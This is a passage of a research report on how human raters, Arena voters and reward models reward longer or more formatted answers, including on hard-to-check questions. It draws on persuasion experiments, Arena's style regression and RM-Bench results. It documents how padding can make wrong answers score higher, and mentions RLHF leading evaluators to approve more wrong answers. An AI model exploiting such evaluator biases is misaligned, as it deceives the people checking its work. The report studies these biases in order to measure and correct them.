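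The 30% figure is roughly what *U-Space* would suggest, but is probably too pessimistic for two answers to the same question. The studies above also measure how hard a problem is to solve. When an evaluator has an answer key, a hard problem belongs in the top row.

### How difficulty can imitate or hide a growing bias

Longer answers leave room for larger differences in length. Suppose an evaluator adds 0.1 units to an answer's score for every 100 extra words. If two equally good answers differ by 50 words on easy questions and 500 on hard ones, the evaluator picks the longer one 52% of the time on easy questions and 69% on hard ones, even though the preference per word is the same. If instead doubling an answer's length always has the same effect, the effect per 100 words will look smaller on hard questions, where answers are longer.

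The gap in length between models' and students' answers also depends on the kind of task. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), models' answers were 3.5 to 5 times as long as students' for written reflections, two to three times as long for short answers, and about twice as long in one programming exercise. A researcher who used reflections as the hard-to-check task and code as the easy one could mistake this difference in length for a difference in evaluators' bias.

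Coverage can also make evaluators seem to rely more on length when questions are harder. If harder questions have more parts, a fuller answer earns more marks, and the correlation between length and score rises even when the judge counts only correct points. But if wrong answers tend to be longer on hard questions, a competent evaluator will often choose the shorter answer because it is right, and a preference for length may not show up in the raw choices.

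Pooling different questions can hide a pattern too. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) had judges score 1,200 responses for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. The rank correlation between length and score was only 0.18 overall, but above 0.5 in two of the seven categories. In another it was negative, because the most flattering replies were short and effusive. These results cannot show whether the positive correlations arose because judges reacted to length or because flattery takes more words.

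Answer length isn't a reliable measure of difficulty either. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that many questions that get long reasoning need little or none.

### Adjusting, matching and rewriting

Researchers can try to remove the effect of length statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fitted a model to a GPT-4 judge's choices, with one term for the systems that wrote the answers, one for the instruction and one for the difference in length. The researchers then set the length difference to zero to predict which system would have won if the answers had been equally long. Before the adjustment, GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 23% to 64%, depending on whether its prompt asked for brevity or detail. Afterwards, the range was 42% to 52%. The adjusted ranking of models also agreed more closely with human votes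 on Arena, whose operators make a similar correction for style.

Using regression to adjust for length can attribute an answer's other faults to its length. To test this, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were already good and about as long as the baseline's. The adjustment attributed the bad results to shortness and raised the win rate from 4% to 26%. Penalizing the length term reduced this to 12%. The adjustment may also restore credit that an answer deserved to lose. For the brief answers in Hu and colleagues' study, it predicted a win rate of 35%, but people had preferred them only 11% of the time.

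The model estimates a single length effect for each system across all instructions, so it cannot show whether that effect grows as answers get harder to check. Testing that would require letting the length effect vary with an independent measure of each answer's difficulty to check.

Hu and colleagues prefer to match lengths. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five bands of 200 words each, and compared each answer with a reference from its own band. GPT-4's win rates then came within about one percentage point of people's. However, answers of 210 and 390 words count as matched, and a reference written to fill 900 words may be padded. Agreement between GPT-4 and people also doesn't rule out a bias that both share. Matching removes most of the variation in length needed to measure a preference for longer answers. If wrong answers are usually longer on hard questions, matching also discards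 many of the most typical cases.

Rewriting answers comes closest to an experiment. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* presents each question in four versions, with the correct option always in the same position: all options long, all short, only the correct one long, and only the correct one short. For open-ended answers, researchers can rewrite a right and a wrong answer in several styles, as in RM-Bench, a test for reward models.

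It is hard to change an answer's length without changing anything else. Hu and colleagues warn that expanding or cutting an answer may alter its meaning or quality, and their tripled answers lost because repetition is itself a fault. *U-Space* lengthened answers without adding information by inserting a count from one to as high as 20,000 before the unchanged answer. That works for testing measures of a model's uncertainty, but an evaluator would spot such filler at once and may react differently to plausible padding. More natural rewriting can change how easy an answer is to check. A proof that spells out every line of algebra is longer, but a mistake in it may also be easier to find.

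A convincing test would therefore start with right and wrong answers, write a short and a long version of each, and have experts with plenty of time confirm that both versions make the same claims. It would then estimate discrimination and cue weight separately for when checking is easy and when it is hard. The examination study offers a simple way to vary how hard checking is without changing the questions, which is to give the official answers to some judges and not to others.

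## People judging by length and style

Psychologists asked people to judge long and short versions of the same argument decades before chatbots existed. Some of these experiments also compared readers who knew the subject with readers who didn't, so they roughly test whether people rely more on length when they are less able to check what they read.

### Long arguments and uninformed readers

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closest, with an experiment on 120 psychology students. The students had two minutes to list their beliefs about preserving the environment and another two to list things they had done about it. The researchers used the number of items to measure how much each student could draw on when checking an argument. They then split the students into three groups of about 40, who had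 listed fewer than four items, four to six, or more than six.

One or two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a supposed graduate student in biology argued against preservation. His three arguments were either strong or weak, and either long (about 160 words on average) or short (71 or 83 words). Students in a pretest found the long and short versions about equally strong, so the extra words were almost all padding. After reading the interview, the students gave their own opinions and rated the message and the speaker, all on 15-point scales. The table shows differences between average scores in points, with positive numbers favouring the speaker.

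| Student's knowledge | Effect of strong arguments on opinion | Effect of long arguments on opinion | Effect of long arguments on rated validity | Effect of long arguments on speaker's rated expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.8 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Medium | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| High | +1.1 | +0.1 | +1.4 | +2.2 |

Long arguments moved the least informed students 1.5 points further towards the speaker's position than short ones did, but length made little difference to the others. The best informed students responded to the strength of the arguments instead. This looks like people judging by length when they cannot judge the content.

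However, the difference between the groups is uncertain. Wood and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of length in the low-knowledge group but not in the other two, which does not establish that the groups differ. Their direct test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not significant (p < .17). The test statistics imply that the effect was about 1.4 points larger in the low-knowledge group than in the high-knowledge group, with a standard error of about 0.8. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to three points.

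In the two right-hand columns, the best informed students responded most to length, which does not fit the theory well. These ratings are relevant because grading an AI answer is more like rating a message than like changing one's mind about the environment. The pattern may well be due to chance, since each combination of conditions had only 8 to 14 students and the groups did not differ significantly on either rating. Across all the students, though, a long message made the speaker seem more expert (p = .05). Wood and colleagues suggest that informed readers also form an impression from length, but that what they learn from the arguments overrides it when they decide what to believe. If so, asking evaluators for an overall impression may bring out a length bias that would not affect their considered judgment of the facts.

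The low-knowledge students were also better at checking arguments than the study's design assumes. They rated strong messages 4.1 points more valid than weak ones, nearly as large a gap as the 4.5 points among the best informed. The strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while one weak argument relied on a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. Students could notice that difference without knowing much about the environment, so the reputation of a source was probably another cue for the low-knowledge group.

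The researchers also did not assign knowledge at random. In a pretest, students who could list more about the environment also cared more about it, with a correlation of 0.51. Knowledge of a different topic did not predict how students responded, so general ability is unlikely to explain the results, but interest in the environment might.

### Ability, motive and ambiguous arguments

People who are able to check an argument may not bother if they don't care about the subject. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) propose that careful thought about a message depends on both ability and motive. In their theory, people who think carefully respond to the message's arguments, while others rely on "peripheral cues" such as an attractive speaker or the sheer number of arguments. Knowledge and a comprehensible message make careful thought possible, distraction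 interferes with it, and personal relevance motivates it. As ability or motive declines, cues become "relatively more important".

The word "relatively" leaves open whether people give the cue more weight or just give the arguments less. The theory would hold if the cue weight stayed fixed and discrimination got worse, so even strong evidence for it would not show whether the cue weight grows.

Most of the supporting experiments vary how motivated readers are. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had undergraduates read a case for a policy they opposed. How far they were persuaded depended on the quality of the arguments when the policy would affect them personally, and on the expertise of the source when it would not. As in the environment experiment, the less involved readers recognised that strong arguments were better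 but didn't find them more persuasive.

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo had participants read either three or nine arguments for a graduation exam that would start the next year or ten years later. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), a Japanese summary of the experiment, the number of arguments mattered when the exam was ten years away, but their quality did not. Readers were more involved when the exam was a year away, and quality then mattered. Number had no effect by itself for these readers, but extra arguments helped a strong case and hurt a weak one.

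That last result shows why the number of arguments is an imperfect stand-in for length. Nine poor arguments give a careful reader more evidence that a case is poor, but padding an answer with restatements adds nothing new to evaluate, so careful readers would probably ignore it or find it irritating. Chaiken (1980) found a different pattern, in which six arguments persuaded involved readers more than two did but made no clear difference to uninvolved ones. This makes sense if the involved readers were responding to the content of the extra arguments. It also means that the number of arguments affects inattentive readers less dependably than the 1984 result suggests, perhaps because they notice the difference between three and nine more readily than between two and six.

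Chaiken and Maheswaran came closer to varying how hard a message is to check. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), people read a message from a source with high or low credibility, and its arguments were clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous. When the researchers presented the task as unimportant, only the source's credibility affected people's attitudes, even when the arguments were easy to evaluate.

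In the paper, when the task was important, clear arguments could determine people's attitudes on their own, but ambiguous arguments let the source influence how people interpreted the content. A reader who trusts the source may find an ambiguous argument convincing and then believe that the argument itself persuaded them.

If length works in the same way, its effect could be hard to detect by asking evaluators for their reasons. An evaluator who assumes that a detailed proof is probably right might read a doubtful step generously, then cite that step as a reason for the high mark. In the statistical model above, the errors in the check and the cue would no longer be independent, because the cue would have affected the check. However, the experiment was about credibility, and a trusted source is usually better evidence than a high word count.

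### Advice on hard questions

Research on advice seems to offer a simpler test, because experimenters can measure how much people use the advice they get. Gino and Moore reported in 2007 that people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones. According to Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, a page on where the paper's data came from, Don Moore never had the raw data and believes that Francesca Gino collected and analysed them. Moore adds that a replication fails to confirm the results, and that he is unsure whether the paper's claims are true. It would be unwise to rely on these results.

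There is better evidence in three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,500 participants, which Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran online. People guessed how many others were in a photograph, received a suggested number and guessed again. The weight they put on the advice is the fraction of the distance they moved towards it:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

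In the first experiment, people gave advice 0.08 to 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, depending on what else the analysis took into account. On this scale, someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and changes to 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People also took longer over the hard photographs, were less confident and made larger errors, so these photographs were harder for them.

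In the first two experiments the advice was always the correct number, so this increase is not a bias. People who were less sure of their own count were right to rely on the advice more, as the precision-weighting model predicts. In the third experiment, half of the suggestions were twice the true number, and participants gave these less weight than the accurate ones.

The label on the advice is a better analogue of style. The number was the same, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. Across the three experiments, the algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by 0.03 to 0.11 on easy photographs, and by about 0.04 more on hard ones. Each experiment's estimate of this further increase was only just distinguishable from zero, but the three estimates were almost identical.

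These experiments provide the best evidence here that a cue can influence people more as a question gets harder, because the label varied while the content stayed the same. But relying on the label differs from favoring longer answers. A person might reasonably think that an algorithm trained on thousands of images counts crowds better than people do, whereas restating a point adds no evidence for it. People also moved further towards advice on hard photographs, whatever its label, so a label that changed this movement by the same proportion on easy and hard photographs would have a larger absolute effect on the hard ones.

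### Experts and promises

People can rely on cues such as familiarity even when they know enough to check a statement. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that people rated statements they had read before as truer than new ones, even when the statements contradicted something they knew. Recalling a fact takes some effort, while a familiar statement feels right immediately. This effect therefore does not depend on answers being hard to check.

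Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested the effect of length at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They lengthened peer reviews by adding a substantial amount of uninformative text, then randomly assigned people from the conference community to evaluate either the originals or the longer versions. These evaluators knew the field, and they gave the longer versions higher scores for quality. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random and added no useful information, the higher scores show a length bias in the sense used here.

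It is less clear whether the reviews were easy for the experts to check. Anyone can notice repetition in a review, but deciding whether its criticisms are fair may require reading the paper closely. The trial shows that experts can have a length bias, but it did not compare the size of that bias between reviews that are easy to evaluate and those that are hard. Together with the expertise ratings in the environment experiment, the trial makes it hard to argue that only uninformed people respond to length.

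The size of such effects may also depend on who takes part. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman, 2026) combined 18 experiments with 14,188 participants in total. The experiments varied cues such as the source of a post or signs that other users approved of it, but not length. On average, the cues raised perceived credibility by about 0.3 standard deviations, and they affected students more than other participants. Most of the persuasion experiments above used students, so they may overstate how strongly other adults respond.

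Unlike the expert reviewer, some evaluators have almost nothing to check. In *Promises and lies*, Chen and Houser (2016) collected handwritten notes from a game in which one player tried to persuade another to enter a partnership. If the other player agreed, the writer could share the proceeds or take everything. Another 93 students then read the notes, guessed what each writer had done, and were paid for correct guesses. The notes averaged about 8 words in one version of the game and 14 in the other.

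Readers trusted longer promises more. Ten extra words made them about 3 percentage points more likely to believe a promise, after accounting for mentions of money and words such as "we" and "us". But longer promises were not more honest. Dividing the 62 promises by length gives:

| Promises | Share of readers who expected the writer to cooperate | Share of writers who did |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter (24) | 69% | 75% |
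| Longer (38) | 72% | 47% |

Going by the raw figures, readers should have trusted the long promises less. Much of this seems to be due to their content, because those that mentioned money were especially likely to be broken. In a regression that controlled for content, length had no clear effect on whether writers kept their word. Readers relied on length and overlooked the mention of money, which was more informative. They judged promises correctly 53% of the time, compared with about 51% for random guessing.

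This is a good example of people using length when they can't check. But there was no comparison group who could check, for instance by seeing how the writer had behaved in earlier games, so it doesn't show that people use length more when they can't. The writers also chose the lengths themselves, so a long note may have seemed sincere for other reasons. Perhaps readers took the effort of writing by hand as a sign of commitment. Chatbots can produce a thousand words without that effort, but readers may still give them credit for it.

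### People rating AI answers

People seem to find longer AI answers more trustworthy. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that longer explanations from a language model increased users' confidence in its answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Expressions of certainty had a similar effect. Confidence is the relevant outcome for an evaluator, and relying on length is hard to defend when it raises confidence without any gain in accuracy. To show that the effect is stronger when answers are harder to check, a study would also need to measure how well the same users could have checked each answer without the explanation.

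*Plausibility as Failure* reports that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser. Three academics assessed anonymous answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The first had ten questions about real events, the second seven everyday problems, and the third six questions designed to mislead the chatbots, such as one about a charter that did not exist.

When asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, one chatbot wrote 1,551 words and the other three wrote between 386 and 914. The researchers judged that the longest answer was not better in proportion to its length, but the evaluators did not always criticise it. They sometimes marked down answers with few references, and complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. None of them objected when a chatbot correctly replied that a charter did not exist and then speculated at length about the changes in it.

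But the study can't establish that reliance on cues grew. The researchers changed the questions and the evaluation form in every round, and in the last round they replaced scores out of five with yes-or-no reports of errors. By then the evaluators also had more practice and may have been more tired. There were only three evaluators, so a change in one person's habits could look like a general trend. Because the researchers didn't deliberately vary the length of answers, it is also hard to know whether an evaluator who rated a long answer highly was responding to its length, its references or something else.

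The expert evaluators were communication researchers interested in generative AI, and they already knew the purpose of the experiment. That background did not make them experts on bus regulations or Portuguese health policy. Comparing experts with lay people is informative only if the experts are better at telling good answers from bad ones in the particular set being judged, which researchers can measure.

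Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved more wrong answers after RLHF, but the study set different time limits for passages and programs. A difference in results between the two could therefore come from the task, the time limit, or both. If researchers randomly gave people three or thirty minutes to check the same program, and varied how much commentary came with it, they could estimate how time affects people's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones and how much they rely on the commentary.

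### What Arena's style correction measures

Public comparison sites have far more data than any of these experiments. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to its votes, with a strength β for each model in place of a score for each answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended the formula to include style:

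P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄).

Z₁ is the difference in length between the two answers, and Z₂, Z₃ and Z₄ are the differences in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients γ together by finding the values that best predict the votes. A model's new strength is an estimate of how often it would win if its answers matched its opponents' on these four measures.

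The researchers measure length in tokens and divide the difference by the total:

Z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Before any further rescaling, the result is always 0.33 when one answer is twice as long as the other, which helps when comparing prompts that get short answers with prompts that get long ones.

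Length was the dominant style factor, and formatting had much smaller effects. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* updated the coefficients in April 2025 and added emojis and tone, as classified by a language model. Selected coefficients appear below, with the change in the odds of winning for each unit of the feature, as scaled in the regression.

| Feature | Coefficient | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
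| Length | 0.2381 | +27% |
| Headings | 0.0290 | +2.9% |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | +2.9% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | +2.0% |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | +1.4% |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.4% |

The length coefficient is about eight times the next largest in the table. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one extra unit of length would give the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. Long answers tend to contain more headings and lists, so the regression has to estimate separate effects for features that usually appear together, and those estimates may not hold on other sites. In Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis of the French comparison site, bold text was more strongly associated than length with winning after a single exchange.

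When Li and colleagues adjusted the rankings for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. In separate rankings for hard prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B up to third.

The changes in rank on hard prompts don't by themselves show that voters rely more on length there, because the size of a change also depends on several other things. If two models' strengths differ by only 0.01, a tiny correction can swap them. A model also moves further if its answers are especially long on hard prompts, even when voters respond to length as they do elsewhere. Comparing the length coefficients for hard and easy prompts would help, but the 2025 coefficients cover all prompts together.

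### Letting the length effect vary with difficulty

The votes could answer a more specific question with a small change to the regression. Let H be 1 for a prompt whose answers are hard to check and 0 for any other prompt. For simplicity, write Z for the difference in length and leave out the other features. The model becomes

P(A beats B) = σ[(β_A − β_B) + H(α_A − α_B) + γZ + δHZ].

The length coefficient is γ on easy prompts and γ + δ on hard ones. A positive δ would mean that length is more strongly associated with winning when answers are hard to check. A separate difficulty term is unnecessary because both answers respond to the same prompt, so difficulty alone cannot give either one an advantage.

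The α terms let each model's relative strength differ on hard prompts. Without them, δ could be positive even if no voter cared about length. For example, if one model writes long answers and is also unusually good at hard problems, a regression with a single strength per model would underestimate how often that model should win on hard prompts, and may attribute the extra wins to its longer answers.

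There is enough data to estimate δ precisely. If Z has a standard deviation of 1 and most contests are fairly close, the standard error of δ is roughly

2√(1/n_hard + 1/n_easy),

where n_hard and n_easy are the numbers of votes. With a million votes, a fifth of them on hard prompts, this comes to 0.005. A δ of 0.02, less than a tenth of the overall length coefficient, would be four standard errors from zero. Correlations between length and the other variables would make the estimate less precise, as would repeated votes by the same people, but probably not enough to matter.

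The harder problem is deciding which prompts belong in the hard group. Chatbot Arena's existing "Hard Prompts" category is one candidate. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, had a language model check more than a million prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. About 20% of the prompts met at least six criteria and were counted as hard.

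These criteria describe what a prompt demands from the model rather than how well the user can check the answer. One of the hard examples asks for a step-by-step solution to a famous integral, whose value anyone can look up. Another asks for graphics code, which the user can run to test. A request for advice on how to pick someone up met only two criteria, yet it's hard to say what would count as checking the answer. Specificity, one of the criteria, may even make an answer easier to check, because the user has stated what it should contain.

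Prompts labeled hard can also come from people who are unusually good or unusually bad at checking the answers. One such prompt comes from someone setting up a home email server, who describes the network in detail and asks whether a particular configuration would work. This person could probably spot a bad answer that most voters would miss. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* reports that the share of hard prompts rises during the school year, when students may be asking for help with homework. A student who needs help with a problem often can't judge the solution well.

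Other categories have different drawbacks. Arena's maths category contains well-defined problems with objective answers, but they range from simple derivatives to work that few voters could follow. Its creative writing category includes tasks with no correct answer. Labelling errors would also make categories look more alike than they are. When Arena tested its creative writing classifier against a stronger model's labels, only two thirds of the prompts it classified as creative were also labelled creative by the stronger model. If the true length coefficient were 0.40 for creative prompts and 0.20 for others, this error alone would reduce the creative category's estimate to about 0.33.

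The voters' own accuracy would be a better measure of H. Researchers could take prompts with known answers and keep the votes in which one answer was right, the other was wrong, and the two had similar lengths and formatting. They could then measure how often voters picked the right answer. Grouping types of prompt by this rate would separate a simple derivative from an advanced proof, even though both are mathematics. To avoid using the same votes twice, the researchers could group the prompts with one half of the data and estimate δ with the other.

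### What a positive result would mean

Even with a good measure of difficulty, δ could be positive without voters relying more on length when prompts are hard. Li and colleagues point out that writing out the steps of a solution to a reasoning question may make an answer both longer and better. This is likely to happen more on hard prompts than on easy ones. If voters ignored length, but each extra unit of length came with a real improvement worth 0.1 on hard prompts and nothing on easy ones, δ would still be 0.1. If wrong answers tend to be longer on hard prompts, this would instead lower δ and might hide a growing bias.

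A δ of zero would also be ambiguous, because the same length coefficient decides more contests when voters see a better model's advantages less clearly. Researchers would have to report both δ and the spread of the models' strengths on each kind of prompt to show whether style matters more relative to substance.

Knowing which answers were correct would remove only part of this confounding. Two correct answers to a maths problem can differ in how well they explain the solution, and a voter who prefers the fuller one may have good reason. Users also choose their own prompts, how long to spend on the answers and whether to vote. People who vote on difficult prompts may be more patient than other users, or may like detail more.

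Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and hope to run randomized trials of length and formatting. A trial on a comparison site could randomly show each user either the original answer or a padded version. Comparing the votes would give the effect of padding on each kind of prompt. A larger effect on hard prompts could still reflect differences in who asks them. To address that, the trial could also randomly give some users a worked solution or a set of tests before they vote.

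## Reward models and the size of the style effect in each domain

Researchers can change how well people check an answer only by changing how much time or help those people get. With reward models, researchers can compare domains instead, because the same model may identify nearly every unsafe reply but do little better than chance when judging computer programs. They can also rewrite each answer in several styles and score every version without the fatigue that affects human evaluators.

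### Nine comparisons for each question

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, with 1,327 prompts about chat, maths, code and safety, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a correct answer, and people verified both versions. Some of the safety prompts are harmful, so the right answer is a refusal. Others only sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right answer is to help the user.

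Each answer exists as a short summary, as detailed plain text, and as detailed text with headings, lists and bold type. Pairing the three right versions with the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons, in three groups:

| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
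| Right answer detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A comparison is "Easy" if the right answer has the more elaborate style and "Hard" if the wrong answer does, regardless of how difficult the question is. A comparison about an advanced proof would count as Easy if the valid proof were the longer one. Normal accuracy, measured when both answers have the same style, is a better guide than these labels to how well a model can check the answers. The model's style gap is its Easy accuracy minus its Hard accuracy.

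In one example, a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48. It scored the same sentence 4.47 when "superposition" was changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false version's score to 4.66.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones. Its Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, where guessing would have scored 50%. NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron-340B-Reward reached 56.1% on Hard comparisons overall. Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety, and overlapped heavily in maths and code.

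The Hard comparisons may exaggerate the bias in chat. Short chat answers average 40 tokens, while detailed ones average between 351 and 489. A wrong answer may contain a single planted error, so someone could reasonably prefer a long, mostly accurate explanation to a correct sentence or two.

### A wide gap where the model cannot check

In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from the language model Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 preference pairs. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over five training runs, with tasks ordered by Normal accuracy. The last two columns were calculated for this report by applying the probit formulas given earlier to the published Easy and Hard accuracies.

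| Task | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap | Discrimination | Cue weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 2 points | 2.12 | 0.25 |
| Answering harmless requests | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | 21 points | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 61 points | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Maths | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% | 67 points | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% | 44 points | 0.03 | 0.58 |

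For chat, the inverse normal function converts 90.5% to 1.31 and 29.9% to −0.53. Half the difference between these values is the cue weight, 0.92, and half their sum is the discrimination, 0.39. Style therefore affects the reward model's choice more than twice as much as correctness does.

The style gap is 2 points where the model almost always recognises the right answer and 44 to 67 points where it often cannot. Maths and code are among the worst cases, even though their answers are the easiest to check with the right tools. One RM-Bench task is to write a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The prompt includes the example 14.5 → 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14. Running the program on the example would reveal the error, but a reward model scores the text without running it. By contrast, it may recognise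 a refusal from its first few words.

Most of the widening in the style gap comes from the loss of discrimination, and would occur even if the model gave style the same weight on every task. With a fixed cue weight of 0.66, roughly the average of the five estimates, the gaps would be 7, 26, 46, 48 and 49 points, in the order of the table. The actual gaps are 2, 21, 61, 67 and 44.

The estimated cue weight rises fourfold from refusals to maths, then falls in code, where discrimination is weakest. Precision-weighting predicts a tenfold rise from refusals to maths if noise in the check is the only source of inconsistency, and a further rise in code. Estimated the same way, the cue weight for the best model of 2024 is 0.20 and 0.27 on the two safety tasks, 1.02 in chat, 0.86 in maths and 0.60 in code. Both models give style less weight in safety, but neither model's cue weight rises steadily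 as discrimination falls.

### What the cue weights leave out

The fall in code may be an artefact of length. Going from a short right answer to a detailed one means going from 40 tokens to 351 in chat, but only from 503 to 628 in code, where the program itself takes up much of the space. Across the Easy and Hard comparisons, the two answers differ by about 277 tokens in chat, 267 in maths, 256 in safety and 110 in code. Dividing each cue weight by these differences gives the weight per 100 extra tokens:

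| Task | Cue weight per 100 extra tokens |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.10 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.22 |
| Chat | 0.33 |
| Maths | 0.38 |
| Code | 0.53 |

On this measure, the Gemma model's reliance on style rises at every step as discrimination falls. Measuring length in doublings gives the same order. But the adjustment attributes the whole style effect to length. The formatted versions of code answers add headings and lists but few tokens, so if formatting has its own effect, the figure for code is too high. The adjustment also uses one average length for both safety tasks, although refusals and full answers probably differ in length.

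The effect of an extra token may also depend on how long the answer already is. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly with length for short answers and more slowly for medium ones. For long answers, the relationship was weak and erratic. Part of the rise for short answers may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out what the user needs. This flattening does not explain why the estimated effect of an extra token is larger in code than in chat. Even short code answers run to about 500 tokens, so if the bias flattens in this way, an extra token should matter less in code.

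The unit of measurement is a more serious problem. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so the "noise" in these estimates is mostly variation between pairs. Suppose the more elaborate style always adds 2 points to a score. If the right answer's lead over the wrong one has a standard deviation of 8 points among safety pairs and 2 points among maths pairs, the cue weight will be 0.25 for safety and 1 for maths, even though the bonus is the same. Smaller variation in maths is plausible, because a right and a wrong solution may differ in only one or two steps. Researchers would need the raw scores to tell whether a higher cue weight reflects a larger style bonus or less variation between pairs.

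The estimate for refusals is also imprecise because accuracy there is close to 100%. Moving Hard accuracy up or down by 1.2 points, its standard deviation across training runs, changes the cue weight to 0.15 or 0.32. The probit model fits only roughly. It predicts a Normal accuracy of 65% in chat from the Easy and Hard results, but the actual accuracy is 73%.

The reward model may rely more on style when answers are harder to check, but five tasks and one model are far from enough to establish this. The tasks differ in too many other ways, including their coverage in the reward model's training data.

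### The same answers and different training data

The detailed RM-Bench results include four 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tulu series, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different source. The sources were votes on Chatbot Arena, preferences from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on helpful and harmless replies, and an AI-ranked collection called Nectar. In maths, all four models were near chance when the styles matched. The cue weights below again come from the probit formulas.

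| Training data | Maths: Normal accuracy | Maths: Easy / Hard | Maths: cue weight | Refusals: Normal accuracy | Refusals: Easy / Hard | Refusals: cue weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51% | 88% / 14% | 1.13 | 46% | 87% / 8% | 1.26 |
| Stack Exchange | 51% | 86% / 16% | 1.03 | 49% | 86% / 17% | 1.03 |
| HH-RLHF | 56% | 71% / 36% | 0.45 | 90% | 89% / 88% | 0.02 |
| Nectar | 48% | 32% / 64% | −0.41 | 88% | 96% / 70% | 0.59 |

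Difficulty alone does not explain how much a model relied on style, because the four models did not behave alike in maths. The Arena model chose the more elaborate answer most of the time, while the Nectar model leaned towards the plainer one. In chat, the Nectar model strongly favoured the more elaborate answer, with a cue weight of 0.83, even though it was equally unable to check answers in both domains, with a Normal accuracy of 48% in each.

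The refusal results fit the growing-reliance view more closely. The two models that could not distinguish a proper refusal from a harmful reply had style gaps of 70 and 79 points, while the two that usually could had gaps of 1 and 26. All four judged the same pairs, so differences in answer length cannot explain why the gaps varied. Training data might explain it, since a dataset about harmlessness could teach a model both to recognise harmful replies and to ignore their style.

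Low accuracy doesn't always come with a style bias, either. InternLM2-20B-Reward had a Normal accuracy of 68% in maths and 73% in chat. Its style gap was 69 points in chat but −3 points in maths, where style hardly mattered.

### Reweighting the training data

Since the bias depends so much on training data, one remedy is to change how much each training pair counts. Wang and colleagues did this in a way that does not require anyone to decide which pairs are biased. They started with many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model that still fitted its data well. For each copy, they recorded the loss, a measure of error, on the training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. The effect of giving more weight to training pair j is then proportional to

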